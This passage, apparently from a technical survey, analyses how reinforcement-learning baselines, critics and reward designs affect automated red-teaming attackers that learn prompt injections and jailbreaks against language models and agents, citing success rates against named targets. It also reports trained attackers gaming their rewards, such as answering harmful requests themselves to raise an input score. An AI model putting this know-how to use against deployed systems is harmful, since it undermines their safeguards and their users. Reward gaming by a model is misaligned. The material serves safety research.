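This example uses a batch of 64 attempts, eight at each of eight goals, in which one attempt succeeds. The batch mean is 1/64, or 0.016, and the standard deviation is 0.124. The critic in the last row predicts 0.01 for every partial attempt and uses λ = 1.

| Baseline | The success | 7 failures in its group | 56 other failures | Attempts with no update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
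| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 63 |
| Group mean | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0 | 56 |
| GRPO | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0 | 56 |
| Batch mean | 0.984 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0 |
| Batch mean, normalised | 7.94 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Group mean, then batch standard deviation | 7.48 | −1.07 | 0 | 56 |
| Critic predicting 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |

A running average of 0.01 gives the same advantages as the critic. If the stored estimates for all eight goals are zero, the advantages match the first row, and normalising those advantages gives the fifth row.

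The last column greatly overstates the efficiency of the batch mean and the critic. Under the batch mean, all 63 failures change the attacker, but if the score vectors are unrelated and equal in length, the failures account for only 1/64 of the update's expected squared length. The cosine similarity between the update and the score vector of the one success is then about 0.99, compared with about 0.94 for the group mean and GRPO. In every row of the table, the update does very little besides making the attacker more likely to write text like the successful attempt.

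The rows differ more in size. Normalising by the batch multiplies the success's advantage by eight, and the factor grows with the batch. A lone success among 1,024 attempts would have an advantage of 32. Hu and colleagues object to GRPO because dividing by a group's small standard deviation can make advantages explode, but with pass-or-fail rewards and rare successes, dividing by the batch's standard deviation produces larger advantages than GRPO does. If the judge marked the lone success by mistake, the attacker takes a large step towards a failed attempt.

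At a 1% success rate, more than half of all batches of 64 contain no success. Without a critic, such a batch leaves the attacker unchanged under every method in the table. If there is a critic, however, normalisation can reinforce failed attempts. Suppose all 64 attempts fail, and the critic predicted 0.005 for half of them and 0.015 for the rest. The raw advantages are −0.005 and −0.015, which would barely move the attacker. After normalisation they are +1 and −1, so the attacker makes a full-sized update that treats half the failures as successes. Stored estimates that differ between goals have the same effect.

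Qi and colleagues oppose batch normalisation for a related reason and use the raw advantages instead. Near the end of training, when almost every attempt succeeds, batch normalisation turns small errors into large updates. This does not conflict with the results of Hu and colleagues, who compared dividing by the batch's standard deviation with dividing by the group's, not with using the raw advantages.

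### Critics in red-teaming, 2022 to 2024

The earliest trained attackers used critics, and their rewards were much less sparse. Perez and colleagues used A2C to train a 280-billion-parameter language model to write questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot of the same size. To save memory, they used one network for both the attacker and the critic. The critic was a small addition on top of this network that predicted the final reward at every token. They kept the first 64 of the network's 80 layers fixed during training.

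The reward was −log(1 − q), where q is a classifier's probability that the reply was offensive, so two failed attempts could earn different rewards. Training also started from a model fine-tuned on questions that had already worked. This model succeeded 8.7% of the time, and a penalty kept the attacker close to it. Perez and colleagues tried three weights for the penalty.

| Attacker | Offensive replies | Distinct three-word sequences |
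|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| A2C, penalty weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| A2C, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| A2C, penalty weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |

As the penalty weight fell, the attacker succeeded more often and repeated itself more. At the lowest weight, 78% of its questions contained the same word.

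Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this collapse. They argue that the usual reward does not encourage an attacker to look beyond the first few inputs that work. They trained a 137-million-parameter attacker with PPO and rewarded it for the toxicity of the target's response, as scored by a classifier. They also added a bonus for randomness and two for novelty, one for wording and one for meaning, both calculated by comparing each test input with all earlier ones.

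When the target only had to continue a text, the bonuses made the attacker's inputs much more varied than plain PPO's and about as effective. Against two targets trained to follow instructions, the inputs were more varied and more effective. Raising the sampling temperature or the penalty for diverging from the starting model did not improve both variety and effectiveness. Hong and colleagues also tried LLaMA2-7b-chat, which had been trained with human feedback and had produced no toxic responses on a standard set of prompts. Their attacker found 196 inputs that elicited responses the classifier marked as toxic.

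That number probably includes classifier errors. In one published example, the target's reply is a polite statement that a language model cannot become a doctor, and the classifier gives it a 94% probability of being toxic.

The critic is unlikely to have caused the loss of variety in either study, because an attacker rewarded only for success has the same incentive to repeat itself under any baseline. Neither study compared its critic with another baseline, so neither shows how much the critic helped.

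Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced RL-Hammer in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. They chose GRPO over a method with a critic because critics are often unstable, they are expensive to train, and a suitable dataset for one is hard to build in prompt injection.

Later work supports the first reason, although Qi and colleagues show that careful design removes much of the instability. The second reason depends on what the developer pays for. A full-sized critic doubles the memory needed, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), but the shared network of Perez and colleagues avoids most of that increase. A critic also makes no queries to the target, while a group baseline requires several attempts per goal. If the developer pays for each query to a commercial target model, the critic may be cheaper.

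The third reason is weaker as stated, because a critic can learn from the attempts that the attacker makes anyway and needs a separate dataset only for pretraining. But the difficulty is real, since a critic without pretraining learns slowly and a dataset of failures would teach it only to predict zero. Dropping the critic did not remove the difficulty, as Wen and colleagues report that plain GRPO also stayed near zero against well-defended targets.

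### Direct comparisons of critics and group baselines

No published experiment seems to compare a critic with a group baseline in red-teaming while holding everything else fixed. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, simulated control and software agents.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, using the same objective and the same number of attempts per update for both. PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. On mathematical problems, a three-billion-parameter model scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher with the best version of PPO than with GRPO at batches of 4 and 16 attempts. At 1,024 and above, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. For agents that work in a computer terminal, PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher at batches of 128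 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. Each of these agent results comes from one training run.

Their explanation separates two properties of an update. The alignment c is the cosine similarity between the average update and the true gradient. The noise scale ν is the variance of a single attempt's update divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of B attempts, the expected similarity to the true gradient is about

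c / √(1 + ν/B)

Relying on the critic's predictions lowers ν but also lowers c, and a larger batch reduces the noise without making up for the lower c. If PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000, then with 128 attempts the similarities are 0.36 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. Beyond about 2,200 attempts, GRPO has the higher similarity. In the control tasks, this formula's predictions closely matched the measured similarities.

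With a pass-or-fail reward and no critic, the noise scale ν is roughly proportional to 1/p, so it rises as successes become rarer. In the earlier example, 100 successes were needed for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. If successful texts are as varied as they were there, ν is about 10,000 at a 1% success rate and 200,000 at 0.05%. Any batch that an attacker's developer can practically use is then small relative to ν, which by this account favours a critic.

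That conclusion holds only if the critic has learned enough to lower the noise, and Wei and colleagues gave theirs considerable help. In both language-model settings, they pretrained the critic and showed it information hidden from the policy, such as reference answers or grading tests. For the terminal agents, pretraining took 16,000 attempts, slightly more than the 15,000 queries Yin and colleagues used to train an entire attacker. The study varied batch size, reliance on the critic and task complexity, so it does not isolate the effect of rare success.

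Other comparisons are mixed. Qi and colleagues trained a critic on one response per problem and matched or beat a group mean over 16 responses, with the same total number of responses, but they did not count the compute used to train the critic. *Li2SAO* found GRPO better on single-turn reasoning and the critic better on tasks with many turns. According to Wei and colleagues, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) likewise found PPO stronger on longer control tasks. These last two results suggest that a critic would help most with attacks that span many of the target's actions, where it has more intermediate steps to evaluate.

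Hu and colleagues report the opposite order for a seven-billion-parameter model that solves maths problems with a programming tool. PPO averaged 21.9%, GRPO 22.6%, and the group mean with batch-wide normalisation 24.1%. The last method also used a different penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the normalisation may not explain the whole gain.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* uses stored estimates as its baseline. With this method, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 63.8% on competition mathematics when it took a majority vote over 32 answers, compared with 60.4% under GRPO. For single answers the difference was only 0.3 points. The baseline was not the only change, because the new method also trained on 2,048 problems per batch instead of GRPO's 256 and chose them by difficulty. In a separate test, removing the stored estimates made the results much worse. The estimates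 had cut the variance of the advantages by nearly half, as one would expect if the model succeeded on about half its attempts. An attacker that rarely succeeds would gain far less from them.

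## What can be learned from failed attempts

If an attacker succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a developer has good reason to want to learn from the other 99. Each failure provides some information, but far less than a success, because ruling out one text doesn't show which of the others would work.

### Where the freed probability goes

When training makes a failed text less likely, the probability it loses goes to the attacker's other texts. If each text gains in proportion to its current probability, successful texts receive only a fraction p of the lost probability, where p is the success rate. At p = 0.01, 99% goes to other texts that fail. *BroRL* (2025) derives a similar rule for a simplified model that chooses from a fixed list of options.

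If an attacker succeeds 1% of the time and training makes a successful text more likely, nearly all the added probability comes from texts that fail. Moving a given amount of probability towards a success therefore raises the success rate about 99 times as much as moving the same amount away from a failure. To reach a 2% success rate only by eliminating failures, the attacker would have to stop writing failed texts that make up half of its current output.

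*NFT* (2025) expresses the same relationship as an identity:

π = p · π⁺ + (1 − p) · π⁻

where π is the policy, π⁺ is its distribution over successful texts and π⁻ is its distribution over failed ones. *NFT* uses the identity to train a model on its own wrong answers to mathematical problems. If the model is right half the time, its wrong answers differ greatly from its output as a whole. At p = 0.01, π⁻ is almost identical to π, so a sample of failures looks like a sample of everything the attacker writes.

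Failures are more useful when the attacker repeats itself. A language model doesn't store a separate probability for each text, so an update against one failed text also affects similar ones. If the attacker writes variants of one failed text 60% of the time and training removes that habit, all its other texts become 2.5 times as likely, including the successful ones. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) proposes a penalty for wrong answers that grows with the model's confidence in them:

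penalty = −(1/L) · q / (c − q)

Here L is the answer's length, q is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and c is a constant the developer tunes. With c = 1, a wrong answer with q = 0.9 gets nine times the penalty of an equally long one with q = 0.5.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared training on correct answers alone with training on incorrect answers alone. In domains where the model was already strong, either was enough. On logic problems, where models were weaker, training on incorrect answers kept the answers varied, but the variety did not always help. This is to be expected, because training on incorrect answers moves probability from them to the model's other answers, and in a strong model most of it goes to correct ones. An attacker facing a robust target is more like the weak model.

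Failures may still help keep an attacker's output varied. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), training on correct answers alone quickly reduced entropy, while training on incorrect answers alone helped maintain it.

### How the baseline affects exploration

The baseline partly determines how strongly the attacker moves away from its failures. Subtracting it from the reward leaves the average update unchanged but changes the individual updates, which affect what the attacker samples next. An attempt becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. With a very low baseline, training reinforces whatever the attacker happens to write, so the attacker writes it more often and training reinforces it again, whereas a high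 baseline moves the attacker away from what it has just tried.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) separated this effect from noise. The variance of the update rises equally on either side of the minimum-variance baseline b*, so b* − ½ and b* + ½ give equally noisy updates. The paper compared these two baselines on a bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a few options. Here there were three, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the learner initially chose the best one 0.6% of the time. The learner used the natural policy gradient, which in this problem divides each update by the probability of the chosen option.

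With the low baseline, the learner quickly settled on one option, which in some of the 15 runs was the second-best. With the high baseline, every run reached the best option, though convergence could be slower. Some runs with b* as the baseline also got stuck, because b* can be below 0.7, and choosing the second-best option then reinforces it. No run got stuck when the baseline was the mean reward, which usually lies above b* as learning proceeds.

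Chung and colleagues also tested two options with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. With this baseline, choosing the zero-reward option has an advantage of +1, so the learner becomes more likely to choose it again. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the learner settled on the zero-reward option in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, proved that the natural policy gradient converges to the best option with probability 1 if the baseline is the mean reward and the step size is suitable. The baseline makes the updates less aggressive, so the learner never stops trying any option altogether. Lower variance can't explain the convergence, because the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline.

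An attacker can't try every possible text, so it has no such guarantee. With a pass-or-fail reward and rare successes, a baseline of zero behaves almost exactly like the mean reward, since neither reinforces failures. The choice of baseline matters when rewards are graded. If nearly every attempt earns 0.1 for being readable, an attacker with a baseline of zero learns to repeat whichever failed texts it writes first. Subtracting the mean reward largely prevents this.

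A developer could set the baseline above the mean reward to keep the attacker exploring, but this can make learning less efficient. With pass-or-fail rewards, a 1% success rate and score vectors of equal length, raising the baseline from 0.01 to 0.1 nearly doubles the number of attempts needed for the same signal-to-noise ratio.

### Entropy collapse and PISmith

Yin and colleagues designed PISmith for targets that block almost everything the attacker writes. At a success rate of 0.1%, their 15,000 training attempts would contain only about 15 successes. They blame two problems for the poor results of plain GRPO. One is entropy collapse, in which the attacker overfits to the wording of its few successes. Its texts become more alike, which makes it less likely to find a different approach, until it writes nearly the same text every time and learning stops. The other problem, they argue, is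 that the many failures dilute the gradient from the rare successes, even when the attacker keeps exploring.

To prevent collapse, PISmith adds an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours varied output. GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model already contains such a term:

penalty = −(attacker's entropy) + (cross-entropy with the starting model)

Minimizing the penalty raises entropy, but its cross-entropy term also pulls the attacker back towards the starting model, so PISmith keeps only the entropy term.

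An unlimited entropy bonus would cause trouble of its own. When nearly all groups have uniform rewards, the bonus is almost the only influence on the attacker and pushes it towards random text. PISmith therefore applies the bonus only when entropy is below 0.5. For comparison, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% has an entropy of 0.5 in natural logarithms. The strength of the bonus depends on the mean reward r̄ in the current step:

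β = 0.001 + 0.009 · (0.5 − r̄) / 0.5 when r̄ is below 0.5, and 0.001 otherwise

It is about ten times as strong when almost every attempt fails as when half succeed.

To counter dilution, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each successful attempt by

1 + 4 · (0.5 − r̄) / 0.5

where r̄ is now the group's mean reward. The multiplier is 1 once half the group succeeds. PISmith uses groups of 15, so a lone success has a multiplier of about 4.5, which raises its advantage from 3.7 to 16.7. Each failure keeps its advantage of −0.27.

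Yin and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter attacker on 100 examples from one benchmark and tested it on 13 benchmarks against Meta-SecAlign-8B. The table gives the average success rate of a single attempt.

| | Without extra weight on successes | With extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| Without entropy bonus | 5% (plain GRPO) | 9% |
| With entropy bonus | 57% | 87% |

The entropy bonus made the larger difference, and the extra weight helped little without it. The gain from 5% to 57% could have more than one cause, because plain GRPO kept the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which PISmith drops. The comparison between 9% and 87% is a cleaner test of the bonus.

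PISmith's attacker also did well against AI agents on InjecAgent, where at least 95% of single attempts succeeded against each of the four targets. On the harder AgentDojo tests, the rate was only 24% against GPT-5-nano. Adding training tasks from a second agent benchmark raised it to 52%, so the narrow range of training examples had been part of the difficulty.

### Do failures dominate the update?

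The ablation supports the extra weight, but not necessarily the explanation that failures dilute successes. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so the failures' total weight is no larger in magnitude than the successes'. In a group of 15 with one success, the success has a weight of 3.7 and the 14 failures have a combined weight of −3.7.

The failures could still add noise, but if the 15 score vectors are unrelated and equal in length, the failures account for only a fifteenth of the update's expected squared length. If the failed texts resemble one another, they account for up to half, but the update then also cancels whatever the success has in common with them. This leaves the difference between the success and the failures, which is useful to learn.

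Clipping could upset the balance between the success and the failures if the program makes several updates from one batch. PISmith uses PPO's clipping rule, with limits of 20% in either direction. The success has 14 times the advantage of each failure, so it will probably reach its limit first, and then only the failures would affect the later updates. Giving the success extra weight makes it reach its limit even sooner, so it is an odd remedy for this problem. Raising the upper limit, as Yu and colleagues do in *DAPO*, would be more direct.

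Step size is a more likely explanation. For a group of 15 with one success, PISmith's weights have the same effect as lowering the baseline from 0.067 to 0.016 and making the step 4.2 times as large. A higher learning rate would also produce larger steps, but PISmith enlarges them most for goals with few successes. The lower baseline makes the attacker concentrate more on the success it found, which may be why the extra weight did so little without an entropy bonus to preserve variety.

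The extra weight also strengthens successes relative to the entropy bonus. The bonus can act at every step in which entropy is low, while successes appear in only a few groups, so the bonus may undo part of what the attacker learns from them. An experiment could separate these explanations from dilution by multiplying every advantage in a low-success group, including those of the failures, by about four. If the attacker then did as well as PISmith's, dilution would not be the reason. The ablation does not include this test.

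### Changing the weight of failures in reasoning tasks

Researchers who train models on reasoning have tried other ways to adjust the balance. *HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the updates from failures. F-GRPO (Plyusov and colleagues) reduces the updates from groups that mostly succeed, and AVSPO (He and colleagues) gives uniform groups a non-zero advantage. The table shows the resulting advantages for groups of eight.

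| Method | The success, if one of eight succeeds | Each of the seven failures | Each attempt, if all eight fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain group mean | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0 |
| HPO, failures weighted by 0.4 | 0.875 | −0.05 | 0 |
| GRPO | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0 |
| PISmith | 10.6 | −0.38 | 0 |
| F-GRPO, exponent 0.5 | 2.47 | −0.35 | 0 |
| AVSPO | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.81 |

The AVSPO row assumes that nearly all groups in the batch are uniform.

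#### HPO

Hysteretic Policy Optimization (HPO) uses the plain group mean as its baseline and multiplies each failure's advantage by a factor α between 0 and 1. It also divides by the average length of all answers instead of each answer's own length. An adaptive version, A-HPO, sets α to the number of positive advantages in the batch divided by the number of negative ones, with a minimum of 0.4.

Sana and colleagues argue that negative advantages dominate because there are more of them. When successes are rare, a mixed group of eight usually contains one success and seven failures. But each failure's advantage is only a seventh of the success's in magnitude, so the seven failures together equal the one success.

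The method may still help for other reasons. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on examples, then trained it to find faults in 5G networks from measurements.

| Method | Final reward | Mean answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HPO, α = 0 | 0.71 | 16 |
| HPO, α = 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| HPO, α = 0.4 | 0.76 | 471 |
| HPO, α = 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| HPO, α = 0.8 | 0.82 | 715 |
| HPO, α = 1 | 0.72 | 696 |
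| A-HPO | 0.84 | 686 |
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |

When the model learned only from successes (α = 0), its answers shrank to short guesses. A low baseline encourages this kind of commitment. The drop from 0.82 to 0.72 between α = 0.8 and α = 1 is large for such a small change in the weights, so some of it may be due to variation between runs.

On arithmetic puzzles, A-HPO's advantage was not largest where successes were rarest. A three-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 0.54 on the harder puzzles after 200 steps with A-HPO, compared with 0.40 with GRPO, but both methods reached 0.58 after 1,000 steps. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which solved these puzzles least often, A-HPO was slightly behind GRPO after 200 steps (0.17 to 0.19) and slightly ahead after 1,000 (0.23 to 0.20). Even these success rates are far higher than those of an attacker facing a robust target. If successes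 were very rare, A-HPO would also stay at its minimum α of 0.4 and no longer adapt.

#### F-GRPO

F-GRPO addresses successes that the group missed. Suppose a rare kind of success has probability τ, and the overall success rate is p. The probability that a group of G attempts has mixed rewards but contains no success of the rare kind is

(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

The first term covers all groups without a rare success. The other two remove groups in which every attempt is a common success or every attempt fails. With p = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the remaining share is 45% for groups of two, 71% for four, 66% for eight and 4% for 64. Very small groups often provide no training signal, and very large ones usually include a rare success. Groups of intermediate size often train the model on common successes alone.

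Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with plain GRPO. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries was 75.0% with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. Its single-try accuracy rose steadily with group size, from 36.2% to 39.2%. F-GRPO reached 70.3% with groups of eight, about the same as the untrained model's 70.5%, so it restored the range of problems the model could solve but did not extend it.

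Much of that recovery may come from smaller update steps. F-GRPO multiplies advantages by at most 1, so the researchers also ran plain GRPO with a learning rate lowered to match. This alone raised the 256-try figure to 69.2%, while an entropy bonus raised it to 69.5%. F-GRPO had a clearer lead in single-try accuracy, with 38.6% against 37.8% for both alternatives.

F-GRPO also helped in mazes where only one route counted as correct. With groups of 4 to 128 attempts, it solved 75.9% to 96.5% of mazes within 256 tries, compared with 67.3% to 76.9% for GRPO. Since these mazes had no rare alternative answers to protect, F-GRPO's change to the balance between problems must also help.

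In a group of eight with one success, F-GRPO reduces the advantages by only 6%, so it would hardly affect an attacker's early training. It could be more useful later, when the attacker succeeds often on some goals and starts to repeat itself.

#### AVSPO

AVSPO is the only one of these methods that changes what happens when every attempt in a group fails. When it calculates the group's mean and standard deviation, it adds invented reward values, called virtual rewards, that don't correspond to any texts. When nearly all groups are uniform, it adds eight values to an all-failed group of eight, evenly spaced from 0.0125 to 0.1. The 16 values have a mean of 0.028 and a standard deviation of 0.035, so each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.81. Changing the highest value from 0.1 has almost no effect on this advantage, because it scales the mean and the standard deviation equally.

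All eight failures get the same advantage, so the virtual rewards don't distinguish better failures from worse ones. They make every attempt in the group less likely, as a higher baseline would. At a 1% success rate, there are about twelve all-failed groups for every mixed one, and the combined weight of failures under AVSPO is about 30 times that of successes. The average update for a goal still points towards success, but if score vectors have equal lengths, the attacker needs about five times as many attempts as under GRPO for the same signal-to-noise ratio, and about a hundred times as many at a 0.05% success rate.

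He et al. report average gains of 4 to 6 percentage points over GRPO for models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested the two kinds of uniform group separately on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five seeds. Adding virtual rewards only to all-wrong groups raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 58.6% to 63.2%. Adding them only to all-correct groups gave 60.8%, and doing both gave 67.2%. Penalising all-wrong groups helped, but this model solved 31.8% of the test problems before training, so a fair share of the probability taken from wrong answers could go to correct ones.

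Part of AVSPO's average gain over GRPO comes from a smaller drop in accuracy on GSM8K. The same model scored 80.2% on that benchmark before training, 49.8% after GRPO and 59.3% after AVSPO. GRPO lowered the GSM8K scores of all six models, and AVSPO lowered those of five. A method that limits the damage from a poor training setup may not help as much where training works well.

### Turning failures into correction tasks

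All these methods give every failed attempt in a group the same advantage if the reward is pass-or-fail. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, object that an answer with a slip in the last step gets the same penalty as one that was wrong from the start. Their method, CIPO, puts a failed answer back into the prompt, has the model try several times to correct it, and trains on these corrections alongside ordinary attempts. Near misses are easier to correct than badly wrong answers, so they lead to more successes. CIPO also includes some correct answers in the correction tasks and penalises the model if it makes them wrong.

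A four-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4% on six mathematics benchmarks with CIPO and 59.8% with GRPO. CIPO's corrections require extra sampling, so a fairer comparison is GRPO with twice as many attempts per problem, which averaged 61.1%. On programming tasks, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3% with CIPO and 52.8% with the best version of GRPO.

In red-teaming, every corrected attempt would need another query to the target, and most corrections would fail against a robust target. CIPO also favours problems of medium difficulty, which an attacker may not have. But an attacker could see the target's response as well as its own failed text, as the multi-step attackers of Beutel and colleagues do. If 2% of corrections succeeded, compared with 1% of fresh attempts, corrections would give the attacker twice as many successes per query.

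## Rewards that distinguish between failed attempts

A developer can add a second score that varies between failed attempts, such as a judge's rating of how promising each input looks, so that rewards still differ from the group mean when every attempt fails. The attacker then receives an update from nearly every group. But it also starts to optimise the second score, which can rise throughout training without a single success.

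Let h be this substitute score and w its weight. With plain rewards, the average update for one goal becomes

∇p + w · ∇E[h]

where p is the success rate. The first term shrinks as successes become rarer, while the second does not. Suppose attempts succeed 0.1% of the time, half of them satisfy a pass-or-fail substitute, and w is 0.1. If the mean score vectors have similar lengths, the substitute contributes 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.001 = 50 times as much to the average update as real success does. The attacker then gets better at its real task only if the changes that raise h also tend to raise p. A developer can check for this by comparing the substitute scores of successes and failures, though a robust target may yield too few successes for a reliable comparison.

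### A reward for correct format

RL-Hammer shows how a substitute reward can fail. Wen and colleagues wanted their attacker to enclose each test input between special markers, because without this rule it sometimes wrote extremely long, repetitive texts. They tried a separate reward for using the markers correctly. The attacker quickly learned the format but neglected the attack, and its success rate stayed low even when the format reward had a small weight. They give no figures for this experiment.

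A small weight w offers little protection because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. If all eight attempts fail and four have the correct format, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. The weight matters only in the rare groups that contain a success, or if the developer subtracts the group mean without dividing.

Once every attempt has the correct format, the reward is sparse again, and the attacker's output may be less varied than when it started. Wen and colleagues settled on a reward of 1 for attempts that both succeed and follow the format, and 0 for all others. The attacker then gets no reward for format alone, but all failures get the same reward. To get intermediate rewards, they added a second, easier target.

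They saw similar behaviour when they rewarded variety. If the reward measured overlap in wording, the attacker changed capital letters and swapped words. If it measured similarity in meaning, the attacker put an irrelevant question in front of the same text. The variety scores improved, but the underlying strategy hardly changed.

### Comparing each attempt with the best so far

A more informative substitute estimates how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) does this for prompt injection with a method called AutoInject. The attacker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which the program adds to a fixed template. Training restarts for each combination of a user's task and a planted goal. It uses groups of eight and ends after 260 queries, or earlier if the target carries out the planted goal and still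 completes the user's task.

The reward for each attempt is

0.7 · (planted goal achieved) + 0.3 · (user's task completed) + γ · (comparison score)

A second language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, produces the comparison score by comparing the new suffix with the best one found so far. It reasons about which is more likely to work, then answers 1 for the new suffix or 0 for the old one. The score is the probability the model assigns to 1, so two failed suffixes usually get different scores. The weight γ is 0.8 for the first tenth of the query budget, then falls in steps to 0.1 for the second half.

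On AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded on 58% of tasks against Gemini-2.5-flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano. The best handwritten template reached 23.6% and 1.6%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger relative of Meta-SecAlign-8B, AutoInject succeeded on 7 of 32 hard tasks, while no template succeeded on more than one. These comparisons favour AutoInject because it could adapt to each task over up to 260 queries, while the templates were fixed.

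The ablations are more informative about the comparison score. They cover 144 banking tasks and two targets.

| Version | Success, GPT-4.1-nano | Success, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| No comparison score | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| No training of the attacker | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Against GPT-4.1-nano, the comparison score adds little because successes are already common. Against GPT-5-nano, it adds 11.6 percentage points when the attacker is learning and only 2 when its weights are fixed. This is the pattern to expect if the score helps mainly by letting training distinguish between failed attempts. The evidence is limited because the 11.6-point gain amounts to about 17 tasks, and Chen and colleagues list only one random seed for these runs. The untrained attacker also succeeded on 17.4% of the tasks against GPT-5-nano, so many of the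 tasks were easier than those where an attacker might need thousands of attempts.

Both the reward and the attacker's training matter. When Chen and colleagues kept the same reward but replaced the trained attacker with random changes to the best suffix, the success rate against GPT-5-nano on the full benchmark fell from 11.5% to 4.8%.

GPT-4o-mini compares the suffixes without seeing how the target responded to them, so it can reward a suffix that looks persuasive but has no effect on the target. Lowering γ doesn't correct this when successes are rare. If all attempts in a group fail and have the same effect on the user's task, their rewards differ only in the comparison score, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels γ just as it cancels the format weight.

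Early in training, a failure can earn a higher reward than a success. When γ is 0.8, a failed suffix that leaves the user's task intact and has a comparison score of 0.9 earns 0.3 + 0.72 = 1.02. A successful suffix that disrupts the user's task and has a comparison score of 0.3 earns 0.7 + 0.24 = 0.94.

The "best so far" suffix may also be a poor reference. The published algorithm compares the first suffix with an empty text, which probably gives that suffix a comparison score near 1 and a total reward of up to 1.1. The algorithm stores that total and replaces the suffix only when another has a higher one. No later failure can exceed 1.1, and after 30% of the budget is used, even a success gets at most 1.0 if it disrupts the user's task. An early failure could therefore remain the reference for most of the run.

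### Normalising several scores separately

The simplest way to combine several scores is to add them and then subtract the group mean, but the score with the largest spread then determines most of the advantage. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO, avoids this by normalising each score within the group before adding them.

The attacker receives two main scores, called reward channels. One measures how far the target's response meets the goal. The other scores the test input itself, multiplying its faithfulness to the goal by the sum of its fluency and its fit with the assigned strategy. This second channel can distinguish between attempts even if the target refuses all of them. Attackers that reason before writing have a third channel, which scores whether their reasoning is concise and stays on task.

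Suppose four attempts all get weak responses from the target, but their inputs vary in quality. The attack channel has a weight of 1 and the input channel 0.5, as in AdvGRPO.

| Attempt | Attack score | Input score | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.2 | −0.86 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.12 | −1.34 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.86 | −0.45 |

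If the program sums the scores before normalising them, the weighted input scores differ by 0.3 and the attack scores by only 0.04. Attempt 4 then gets a positive advantage for a well-written input that achieved nothing, while attempt 1 gets a negative one despite coming closer to the goal. Normalising each channel separately turns its scores into +1 and −1 before the weights are applied, which reverses the signs of these two advantages. The last column also includes AdvGRPO's final step, which rescales the combined advantages across the batch, here just the four attempts for simplicity.

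Separate normalisation can amplify noise, as GRPO's division does. If the difference of 0.04 is only noise in the judge's scores, that noise now has twice the weight of a real difference in input quality. If all the attack scores are zero, they contribute nothing, and the whole update trains the attacker to write fluent, faithful inputs. The attacker may need to learn this first, but fluency alone won't get it past a robust target.

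Bullwinkel and colleagues found the attacker trying to game the input score. In attacks over several turns, it often answered the harmful request itself instead of writing an input for the target. They added a check that sets the input score to zero when the text contains typical signs of an answer, such as code blocks or numbered lists.

In these longer attacks, each turn also has its own attack score, and the group comparison includes every turn from all the attempts in the group. This gives the attacker more varied rewards, but a turn that the target refuses scores close to zero even if it helps a later turn succeed. The input channel partly compensates by scoring how well the turns build on one another.

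With this method, a nine-billion-parameter reasoning attacker raised its success rate against GPT-4.1 from 0.5% to 71% on a standard set of harmful requests. It started low partly because it tended to decline the task while reasoning. The score for reasoning began near zero and rose after about ten steps. The extra scores therefore helped with the attacker's unwillingness to attack, which is a different problem from a target that resists good attacks. The trained attackers also produced less varied attacks.

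The ablations trained the attacker and target together and measured how often four sets of test attacks succeeded against the trained target, so they don't show how much separate normalisation helped the attacker. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three seeds, and lower figures mean a safer target.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
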